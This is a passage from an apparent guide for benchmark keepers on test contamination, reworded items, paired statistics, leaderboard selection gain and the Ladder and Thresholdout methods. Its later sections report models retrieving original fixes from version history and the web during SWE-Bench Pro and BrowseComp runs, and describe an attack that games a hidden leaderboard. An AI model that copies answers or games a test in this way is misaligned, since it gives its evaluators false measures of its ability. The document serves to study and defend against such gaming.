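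| Changed structure | "Maya buys some boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each box. She gives 8 pencils to her brother and has 52 left. How many boxes did she buy?" | 5 | It applies the old method without checking that it fits, or the new problem is harder |

The first three edits produce reworded items because they keep the correct answer the same, and the last two produce altered items. A model that has memorized "28" can pass all three reworded versions if it still recognizes the problem. Changing the numbers makes the memorized answer wrong. But a model that has learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third will still get the new answer, 53, without understanding the question, and only the item with the changed structure will reveal this.

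Any edit can also lower scores for innocent reasons, and even a shallow edit can have a large effect. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, shuffled the answer options of three multiple-choice tests for ten models that had passed three checks for contamination. On average, the models' answers to 15% to 19% of the items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A model that knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears, so many of these models' answers must have been close to guesses.

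Changing the numbers in an item doesn't guarantee that it is unfamiliar to the model either. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that a GSM8K test problem about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother is nearly the same as a training problem about Diane, Alex and Allison, with different numbers. A developer who trains only on the permitted split therefore still gives the model practice on an altered version of that test item.

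### Making the variants and checking them

A language model can write reworded items in bulk. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini hints such as reordering the clauses or using a more formal tone, then dropped any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. To change names and numbers, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned each problem into a template. A person replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range, and adds conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. A program can then generate as many versions as needed. Changing a problem's structure still requires people who know the subject. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 PhD students to do this.

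The next step is to check that the original answer is still correct. Among the rewriting methods Sun and colleagues tried, one turned "At what age can you vote?" into a longer question about voting in the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Faghih and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the original and reworded questions were interchangeable, and a smaller model to check that each implied the other. People then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the test. Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, at 92.4%, but rose to about 98% when two language models had to approve each rewording.

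The original answer no longer applies to an altered item, so someone has to solve the new problem independently. Huang and colleagues had a second annotator verify each answer, then reviewed every problem on which the answer from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, differed from the answer key. This review finds mistakes with little effort, but it misses any that o1-mini also made. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked ten random variants of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. That rule finds broken questions but not those that have only become harder.

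An evaluator can measure a change in difficulty by having people solve both versions. Different people should take each version, because anyone who has just solved the original knows the method. A second language model costs less than human solvers, but it must be one that was not trained on the public test. Otherwise the originals will be too easy for it, and the evaluator will throw out good variants because they seem harder.

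The evaluator should remove items whose difficulty has clearly changed. Sun and colleagues found an example in another rewritten test, where the original question asked for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, and the new version asked how that reaction compares with other neutralization reactions. Smaller changes are hard to detect in a single item. If ten people attempt each version and 80% of them succeed, the standard error of the difference is about 18 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore remove only items with large shifts, whether they became harder or easier. Removing only those that became harder would make the new version too easy. Averaged over 500 items, the same attempts would show a general shift in difficulty to within about a percentage point, if they are independent. The evaluator should measure that average with new solvers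 after the filtering, for the reason that Engstrom and colleagues found in the ImageNet replacement.

### Comparing each item with its own original

Suppose a model answers 500 test items twice, getting 80% right in the original wording and 75% right in a new wording.

| | Right in the new wording | Wrong in the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the original wording | 355 | 45 |
| Wrong in the original wording | 20 | 80 |

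The two scores differ by 25 items, or 5 points. Under the formula for two separate sets, this gap has a standard error of 2.6 points, so it is about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. But that formula includes the chance that one set drew easier problems, which doesn't apply here because both sets consist of the same 500 problems.

McNemar's test uses the pairing. The 435 items with the same result in both wordings say nothing about which wording is easier, so the test leaves them out. If the new wording made no difference on average, the other 65 items would split about evenly. Write *b* for the number right only in the original wording and *c* for the number right only in the new one. Then

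*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = (45 − 20) / √65 ≈ 3.1.

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 500 tests. The 95% margin of error on the gap is 3.1 points with pairing and 5.2 without it. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, the evaluator needs about 400 pairs like these, or about 1,100 items in each of two unrelated sets. Needing fewer items is the main statistical advantage of editing items over writing new ones. When *b* and *c* add up to fewer than about 25, an exact binomial calculation is safer than *z*.

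If the harness samples answers at random, some items will also land in the two off-diagonal cells by chance, because the model can get an item right once and wrong the next time even when the wording is identical. Running the original wording a second time shows how many items change this way. When each item has several variants, the evaluator should first average the scores across them and treat the item as the unit of analysis, because fifty versions of the pencil problem are not fifty independent problems.

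The test shows whether the wording changed the score, but not why. A result of 45 against 20 can come from leaked test items, a model's tendency to misread certain phrasings, or badly written variants.

### New names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, presented GSM-Symbolic at the ICLR conference in 2025. They made templates from 100 GSM8K test problems and filled in each one 50 times, which gave them 50 sets of 100 problems that differed only in names and numbers. They tested 25 models and found that scores varied considerably from set to set. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

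They also changed the names and the numbers separately. The table gives the percent accuracy on the 100 original problems and the average percent accuracy across the sets of variants.

| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
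| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Changing only the names didn't lower any of these models' scores. Changing only the numbers lowered three of the five scores by about 3 or 4 points, as would happen if the models had memorized answers. Memorization explains Phi-3-medium's results less well, because memorized answers should have failed as soon as the numbers changed. Its score didn't drop with new numbers alone, but it fell 6.5 points when the names changed too.

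Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the drops in score. They also report that every model scores lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, but that comparison uses the full GSM8K test of 1,319 problems. Compared with their scores on the 100 problems that the templates came from, Llama3-8b-instruct and o1-mini score slightly higher on the variants, and GPT-4o scores practically the same (95.0 and 94.9). The full results also seem to contain a copying error, so the base models are best left out of any comparison. Several of them have exactly the same scores on the variants as their post-trained versions, including Llama 3 8B, whose two versions are 20 points apart on GSM8K.

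Harder arithmetic is a competing explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template comes from a problem with a total of 62 toys and an answer of 14. Its variants have totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so both numbers are always larger than in the original. They say they chose ranges close to those in GSM8K and that the models still calculate accurately within the expanded ranges. One template may not be typical of the other 99. Still, Zhang and colleagues discarded 170 finished GSM1k problems because of a slight difference in the size of the answers. An evaluator who uses templates can draw numbers of about the same size as the originals to avoid this problem, or vary the size on purpose. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) mentions a test with six levels of numerical change.

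Mirzadeh and colleagues also overstate the significance of their results. They tested whether the average score on the 50 variant sets differed from the original score, which they treated as a fixed number. An average over 50 sets is very precise, so even small differences come out as significant. But the original problems are a single set, and its score is also subject to chance. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.0 on the originals and averaged 91.7 on the variants, a highly significant difference in their test (p < 0.001). The standard deviation between sets was 2.0 points, so the original score is only 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and an ordinary set could score that high by chance. Gemma2-9b-it's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above its average, which is harder to attribute to chance. For 21 of the 25 models the original score was above the average, but all 25 took the same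 100 originals. If those were slightly easier than their variants, most models would score higher on them even without a leak.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested questions with an added clause that sounds relevant but isn't. One question asks how many kiwis a man picked over three days, and the added clause says that five of the last day's kiwis were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Scores fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, and by 65.7 points for Phi-3-mini. These questions count as reworded items by the definition used here because the correct answer doesn't change, but they also test whether a model can ignore a distraction. A model that had never seen GSM8K could do just as badly on them, so the drops are poor evidence of contamination.

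The newest models in the study, GPT-4o and the o1 series, date from 2024, so the drops in score apply to that generation of models. The strongest of those models already scored above 90% on the variants.

### Changing the method: MATH-Perturb

Huang and colleagues took 279 problems from the hardest of the five levels of MATH and wrote a simple variant of each, which the original method still solves, and a hard variant, which needs a different method. Both variants stay close to the original text but have new answers. In one original problem, the solver has to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a set order and each after the first has to sit next to the previous presenter, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the hard variant as the original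 problem and answered 1/12.

The set allows a useful comparison because 164 of its 279 problems come from the MATH training split and 115 from the test split. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the 18 models.

| Model | Split | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | Training | 32.3 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| MetaMath-13B | Test | 5.2 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| NuminaMath-7B | Training | 51.2 | 44.5 | 18.9 |
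| NuminaMath-7B | Test | 33.0 | 33.9 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Training | 92.7 | 87.8 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Test | 92.2 | 95.7 | 79.1 |
| o1-mini | Training | 93.9 | 93.3 | 79.3 |
| o1-mini | Test | 94.8 | 97.4 | 77.4 |

Simple changes to math problems removed the exposure gain of MetaMath-13B, a small model specialized in mathematics. Its score fell by 25 points on problems from the training split and stayed the same on problems from the test split, ending up between 7% and 8% on both. The simple variants can't have been much harder in general, or the test-split score would have fallen too. Training on the training split is allowed, so this wasn't cheating. But scores on leaked test items should fall in the same way, so problems with known exposure are a good check on whether an edit works.

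The hard variants lowered every model's score, typically by 10 to 25 points. The abstract gives drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but these are measured from the simple variants. Measured from the original problems, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3. If the models had memorized solutions, their scores should have dropped more on the training split than on the test split. o1-mini dropped 15 points on the training split and 17 on the test split, while Gemini dropped 15 and 13. This doesn't rule out a leak, because the MATH test split is also public and developers may have trained on both. Greater difficulty is a simpler explanation, since Huang and colleagues designed the hard variants to require harder problem-solving.

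Huang and colleagues read through wrong answers to find those that came from using the original problem's method on the altered problem, where it no longer works. They estimate that this accounts for 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Each estimate is based on 20 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for o1-mini is about 19% to 64%. It is safe to say that some errors have this cause and that reading the solutions can reveal it when the score alone can't.

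They also put the original problem and its solution into the prompt before asking for the hard variant. This helped with some problems and misled the models on others, and the net gain was under 5 points for most models. Seeing the original can therefore make a model do worse on an altered item. When that happens, the drop in score from the original to the altered version exceeds the gain from exposure, so an evaluator who subtracts the whole drop from a public score overcorrects.

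None of the models was allowed to use a calculator or write code, because a short program can solve many of these problems by trying every possibility. Most current harnesses for difficult tasks allow code, and with it a model may not need a new method to solve a hard variant.

The study dates from February 2025, so it tested no newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that altering programming tasks still lowers the scores of more recent models.

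### Unfamiliar items change with the wording too

A drop in score after rewording doesn't prove memorization, because models also answer reworded questions differently when they haven't memorized the originals. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 families, on reworded items from four tests. They removed as much randomness as possible from the models' answers so that any change would come from the wording. For each item, they compared the result for the original wording with the most common result across all wordings.

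An evaluator who looks only at total scores on GSM8K would miss most of the changes on individual items. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored only 2.3 points lower by the second measure, but its result changed on 17.7% of the items. It went from right to wrong on about 10% of the items and from wrong to right on nearly 8%. GPT-4.1's result changed on 3.1% of the items, split almost evenly between the two directions.

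Memorizing the original text can't explain why a model fails a question in its published wording but solves it in a new one. Faghih and colleagues conclude that some apparent signs of contamination may be sensitivity to wording. This is reasonable, but the study can't show how many of the losses come from wording alone, because the models may well have been trained on all four tests. Sun and colleagues provide better evidence, because the models they used had passed three checks for contamination. Replacing some words with synonyms changed the result on about 7% of MMLU items and 14% of GSM8K items, and rearranging the sentences changed it on 9% and 16%. The checks may have missed some exposure, but probably not enough to account for this many changes.

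Averaged over all wordings, the GSM8K scores of all 13 models tested by Faghih and colleagues fell by between 3 and 6.5 points, whereas on TruthfulQA some models gained and others lost. The shared fall could mean that all the models had memorized some of GSM8K, but it could also come from faulty rewordings. If a rewording changes a question's meaning, a model that answers the new question correctly is marked wrong. People disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they reviewed, the highest rate of the four tests. Errors at that rate could produce most of the fall.

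To find out how much of a fall is innocent, the evaluator should reword items that nobody has published, using the same method, and give the model both versions of those too:

excess fall = fall on the public items − fall on the unpublished items

The unpublished items should be of the same type as the public ones and roughly as hard, because a model's answers change most on questions it can only just solve. The difficulty doesn't have to match exactly, since each item is compared with its own original. If no unpublished items exist, evaluators can test a clean model on both versions of the public items, with the limits already described for matched replacements.

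This control makes the estimate less precise. Suppose, again for illustration, that the evaluator also tests the model in the earlier example on 500 unpublished items, each in two wordings. The model gets 33 right only in the original wording and 28 only in the new one, a fall of 1 point. The excess fall is 5 − 1 = 4 points, but chance now affects both falls, and the margin of error is 4.4 points. The 5-point fall was significant on its own (*z* = 3.1), but the 4-point excess is not. For an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 4 points, the evaluator would need about 1,200 items of each kind. Using several rewordings per item would lower that number somewhat by averaging out the effect of any one phrasing.

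### When the leak survives the rewording

It is also a mistake to conclude that no test items leaked because a model's score doesn't fall on reworded ones. Yang and colleagues trained small models from 2023 on reworded test items and then tested them on the originals. Llama 2 13B, a Meta model, went from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. On HumanEval, a related programming model went from 36.0% to 81.1%, while GPT-4, then the strongest model, scored 67.0%. A standard filter that looks for shared runs of ten words would not have flagged the reworded MMLU questions. Llama 2 13B also improved after training on MMLU questions translated into Chinese, scoring 80.9% on the English originals, or 93.7% if the answer options had stayed in English.

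The models were trained for 16 passes through the MMLU items, so an accidental leak would usually have a much smaller effect. Yang and colleagues scored the models on the original wording, not on a further rewording. Their experiment shows that what a model learns from one wording can carry over to another, and it would be surprising if this worked only from a rewording to the original. A developer who trains on several rewordings of each item, as the software behind Soofi S did by accident with GPQA, could therefore have a model that also passes the evaluator's rewording. The two scores would then agree, so the paired test would not detect the training.

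Rewording the test items removed all that the models of Schaeffer and colleagues had gained from contamination, but Llama 2 13B is nearly 40 times as large as the biggest of those models. A larger model can recognize a reworded question, so rewording probably works worst on the capable models that evaluators most want to check. Evaluators can also search the training data for reworded items if they have access to it.

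Sun and colleagues tested the more common case, in which the original items leak and the evaluator rewords them. They fine-tuned each of their ten models on five tests in two ways. In the mild version, they mixed the test items with 20,000 ordinary training examples and trained on the mixture once, as might happen by accident. In the intensive version, they trained on the test items alone three times, as a cheating developer might. They then applied 20 ways of rewriting a test and measured the fidelity and resistance of each. Fidelity is the share of items on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting. Resistance is the share of rewritten items on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result. A perfect rewriting would score 1 on both. Some of the results for MMLU follow.

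| Rewriting of MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, intensive leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Shuffled options | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six edits combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New recall question on the same topic | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

With no rewriting, the intensive leak changed the result on 15% of the items. It still changed 14% after synonym replacement or translation, and 11% after six edits at once. None of the 16 methods that keep the meaning had significantly higher resistance than the original wording on all five tests. That is a strict standard, and some of the heavier combinations did have significantly higher resistance on MMLU, TruthfulQA or RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places. Still, no method worked reliably,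 and the light edits people use most often hardly worked.

Only the four methods that wrote new questions from the old ones resisted leaks better than the unaltered test on both benchmarks where they were tried, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Their fidelity to the original test was low. A model that gets 60% right on each of two unrelated tests will have matching results on 52% of the items by chance, so 65.5% agreement shows only a weak link to the original. Part of the methods' resistance may also come from easy questions, because a leak can't improve a result that was already right.

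A weakness of both measures is that they count every change, whatever caused it. A clean model's ordinary sensitivity to wording lowers fidelity, so no rewriting could reach a fidelity of 1 with these models. Any fine-tuning, even on unrelated text, changes some of a model's answers and so lowers resistance. This may be why resistance on GSM8K was about 0.75 with almost every method, including no rewording, and nearly the same for both kinds of leak. The contaminated models may have learned to handle such problems in general, or fine-tuning may only have disturbed their answers, and rewording wouldn't undo either effect.

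Translating the items into Chinese raised resistance to the intensive leak from 0.60 to 0.96 on RepliQA, whose facts are invented, so the models mostly couldn't use in Chinese what they had learned in English. On MMLU, translation had almost no effect. An edit that defeats a leak on one test may therefore fail on another, and an evaluator should first try it on a model with a known leak, as Sun and colleagues did. The edits most likely to pass that trial turn the items into new questions, which then need the same difficulty checks as a matched replacement.

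## Running the test repeatedly without leaking it

A hidden test set is too expensive to build for a single use, so evaluators reuse it as developers submit new models. But each use reveals something to the developer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the questions pass through them. The developer also learns from the score whether its latest change helped. A developer who can enter many versions can pick the one with the highest score, which may be due to luck. A model with a web browser or a command line may also find the answers during the test, even if nothing leaked beforehand.

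### Questions on the developer's servers

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed about 2 million of these contests and examined who gets to see the prompts. A developer that serves its own model can record every prompt the site sends to it, while a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could often request only 20% of the data involving its models. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the prompts. Developers can also collect more prompts by entering more versions of a model. When the researchers ran three versions of their own model instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

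To find out whether such records help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. When they raised the share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena, the company that ran the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show a gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores correlate very closely with Arena scores. But a high correlation across models doesn't guarantee that training which raises one score will raise the other.

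Arena's visitors write new prompts every day, so recording them mostly gives a developer practice with those types of prompt. A fixed hidden set is more exposed because each test reuses the same questions. A developer that logs one run has all of them and can prepare answers before the next test.

### The best of 27 equal models

Selection gain can occur without a leak. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model on a hidden set, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. With 500 items, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who reports the best score can expect it to be 83.6%. With 50 items, the standard error is 5.7 points, and the best version would score about 91%.

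| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, on 500 items | In points, on 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 | 14.2 |

A competitor with a better model, at a true 82%, and a single entry would usually lose to this developer.

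These are upper estimates because they assume that the versions' errors are independent. Versions of one model are tested on the same items and tend to fail the same ones. If the items happen to be easy, every version's score rises, and choosing the best version doesn't add to that rise. When any two versions' scores have a correlation of *r*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 would reduce 3.6 points to 1.8.

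The table also assumes that the versions are equally good. If they aren't, the winner is probably both better and luckier than average. Suppose the true accuracies vary as much as the errors do, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The winner's score would then be about 5 points above the average version's true accuracy. About half of that gap would be a real difference in accuracy, and the other half would be luck, which only a test on new items would remove.

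### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected random Arena contests and found that developers were testing unreleased models there under code names. They counted 10 such models from Google, none from universities, and 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks. A developer could withdraw any of these models, and the public saw a score only for the one it released.

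Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena disputes that the practice was secret or reserved for favored developers. It says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had capacity for.

The two sides disagree much more about how much the practice raises a score. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report that testing 10 versions in a simulation raised the best score by about 100 points, but in another they report about 50 points for 20 versions. Both figures can't be right for the same spread of scores, because the expected best score rises with the number of versions. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after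 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough check supports LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes against an equally good opponent, a version's score would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects that the difference is only noise, because the confidence intervals, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score, which here would move the model up four places without improving it.

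In a second trial, two candidates for the final Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and choosing a version that voters really prefer isn't selection gain. But leaderboard readers need to know that they can use the version that won. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

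LMArena's best argument is that new votes keep coming in, and the luck that helped the winner get chosen doesn't carry over to them. If luck added 11 points to a model's score over its first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would cut that excess to about 5.5, and later votes would shrink it further. Under Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, the score of a model that its developer tested before release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several private versions, and the scores of withdrawn versions stay private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a limit, such as three versions at a time. A fixed hidden set needs such limits more than Arena does, because the luck stays in the score until the keeper brings in new items.

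### How scores alone give away a hidden set

A developer can learn more from a series of scores by using each one to guide the next version of the model. Hardt explains that once a team changes its model in response to a score, the model depends on the hidden items, so later scores on them are no longer a fair measurement. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this as a slow leak and mentions that the organizers of ARC-AGI had reported about 10,000 scores on their private tasks by 2024.

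*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises a test score through repeated submissions and takes no skill at the task. Suppose the test consists of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each of these sets is right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote combines their small advantages. After *k* submissions on *n* questions, the final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows as √(*k*/*n*).

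If an attacker submits 100 sets of random answers to a 400-question test, about 50 will score above half. Those will average about 52%, and their majority vote will score about 61%. On new questions, the vote would be right half the time. The attacker doesn't have to see the questions, because a model that picks its answers by an arbitrary fixed rule works as well as a list of random answers. A serious developer has no reason to do anything this crude, but an engineer who keeps each change that raises the score on the hidden test and drops the others is running a slower version of the same process.

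Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse. With the 4,000 hidden answers Blum and Hardt used to simulate the attack, scores would have to be rounded to about 1.6 points or more. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, rounded to a thousandth of a point at the time.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it clearly beats the old one. Let *s*ₜ be the hidden-set score of submission number *t*, *R*ₜ₋₁ the score published before it, and η a fixed margin. The rule, restated here for accuracy instead of error, is:

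- If *s*ₜ > *R*ₜ₋₁ + η, publish *s*ₜ, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, publish *R*ₜ₋₁ again.

With a margin of 2 points and a published score of 80, a submission that scores 81.5 gets back 80, and so does one that scores 60. A submission that scores 82.7 gets back 82. The published score can rise only about 50 times between 0 and 100, however many submissions there are. The rest of the time, the developer can't tell a slightly lucky version from an unlucky one, so a developer trying to game the test has very few useful results to combine.

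Blum and Hardt turn this limit into an error bound. After *t* submissions, the probability that the published score differs from the true accuracy of the best submission by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) · ln(4*t*/η) + 1).

With a well-chosen margin, the error after *k* submissions is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). This bound grows very slowly with *k*, whereas the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow as √*k*. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(*k*)/*n*).

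The guarantee is too weak to be useful for tests of ordinary size. By the formula, keeping the error under 5 points with 95% probability takes about 250,000 items for 27 submissions and about 350,000 for 1,000. The number of submissions hardly matters, but few AI tests have that many items. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the rule did much better in simulation, where its error under attack on the 4,000 hidden answers stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. Blum and Hardt also applied the rule to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. That contest had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the rule doesn't harm honest entrants.

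In a second version of the rule, the keeper doesn't have to choose the margin in advance. The margin is one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the previous best, or about 1.6 points if the two get different results on 65 of 500 items. This standard is lenient, because a submission only as good as the previous best would pass by luck about 15% of the time.

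A developer can get around the rule by entering under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The rule also assumes that each submission gets a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyzes tests that, like many AI benchmarks, return separate scores on several criteria, which readers can weight as they like. The number of items needed then rises exponentially with the number of criteria, and a fairly small number of criteria is enough to eliminate the Ladder's advantage.

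Blum and Hardt suggest that their rule may explain why reusing a test set has often done little damage. Researchers who only ask whether a new model clearly beats the last one are roughly following that rule. This explanation would fit the stable ranking of models that Recht and colleagues found on their new ImageNet images. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* limits the explanation to tests that give little feedback, and adds that commercial stakes now give developers a reason to game the results.

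### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, protect the hidden set in a different way, with an algorithm they call Thresholdout. It needs two comparable sets, one that the developer can study freely and one that it never sees. For a test split at random, these would be the public set and the hidden set. The keeper handles each submission as follows:

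1. Compare the submission's scores on the two sets.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which the keeper adds a small random amount, return the public score.
3. If they differ by more, return the hidden score with some random noise added, and subtract one from a budget fixed in advance.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

In step 2, the developer learns only that the two scores agree, since it could have calculated the public score itself. A developer that doesn't overfit to the public set therefore learns almost nothing about the hidden items and can keep submitting. The noise hides the effect of any single item. This technique comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of submissions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as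 long as the number of disagreements between the scores grows no faster than about the square of the number of hidden items.

This guarantee is even harder to achieve for an ordinary AI test. Under the theorem's constants, keeping the error below 5 points with 95% probability over 27 submissions would require more than 4 million hidden items, even with a budget of one. If the public items are already in the training data, public and hidden scores would also disagree for nearly every model, and each submission would use up some of the budget. But the keeper of a small test can still follow the general plan of revealing as little as possible and deciding beforehand when to stop.

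### Answers found during the test

Limits on scores don't stop a model from looking up the answer while it works. Poolside, a company that builds programming models, had this problem with SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which a model must fix real bugs in public software projects, starting from the code as it was before the original fix. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report that one model's score jumped by 20% (presumably percentage points) over a weekend of training, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because no other test showed the same jump. The project files still contained their version history, including the original fix, and the model had learned to search for it.

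The team removed the leftover history from the task files and sent corrections to the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro and of another test with the same flaw. Records of later runs then showed models looking for the repaired code on GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, and in web archives and software package registries. Blocking GitHub worked for this family of tests, but the harness needed the site to install software, and programmers have good reasons to read other projects' code there. Adams and colleagues decided not to block the whole web, because some tasks require a download and customers will use a model that can search.

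They then added a sentence to the prompt that forbids copying solutions from the web or the version history. In early tests, this reduced copying but did not end it. The rule also makes it fair to penalize a model that copies anyway. The team is also building judges, language models that check the record of each run for known tricks. The judges work well on known tricks but miss new ones, so the company also has people and other models read samples continuously. Some cases remain hard to classify. For example, one model asked to write a graphics program found a similar published program and drew on it, as a human engineer might. The evaluator has to decide before the test which sources are allowed.

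In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the programming software company Cursor, used an automated auditor to read successful runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor classified 63% of them as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Scores dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted web access. As with memorized answers, though, the 63% doesn't measure how much of the score came from copying.

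The corrected version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a rerun of flagged questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that a model can answer only by searching the web. In March 2026, an improved detection method flagged 11 correct answers that several copies of the model, working together, had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaking sources and ran the 11 questions again. The model got 8 of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score to 85.94%. In the same exercise for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model still answered 5 of 11 flagged questions correctly.

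Running the flagged items again is fairer than marking them wrong, which assumes that the model would have failed every one. For the best score with a single copy of Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead marked three flagged answers wrong, which took less work. All these corrections are small, but they cover only what the company detected. Its first method had missed all 11 answers, and the improved one may have missed others.

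To protect its results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test and had another model read the record of every run. People checked the runs it flagged, and Anthropic marked the answers in confirmed cases as wrong. A later search found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

### Working rules for the keeper

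Suppose, for illustration, that a keeper has 1,500 hidden items. The keeper splits them at random into a working set of 1,000 and a reserve of 500, and writes down the following rules before the first test.

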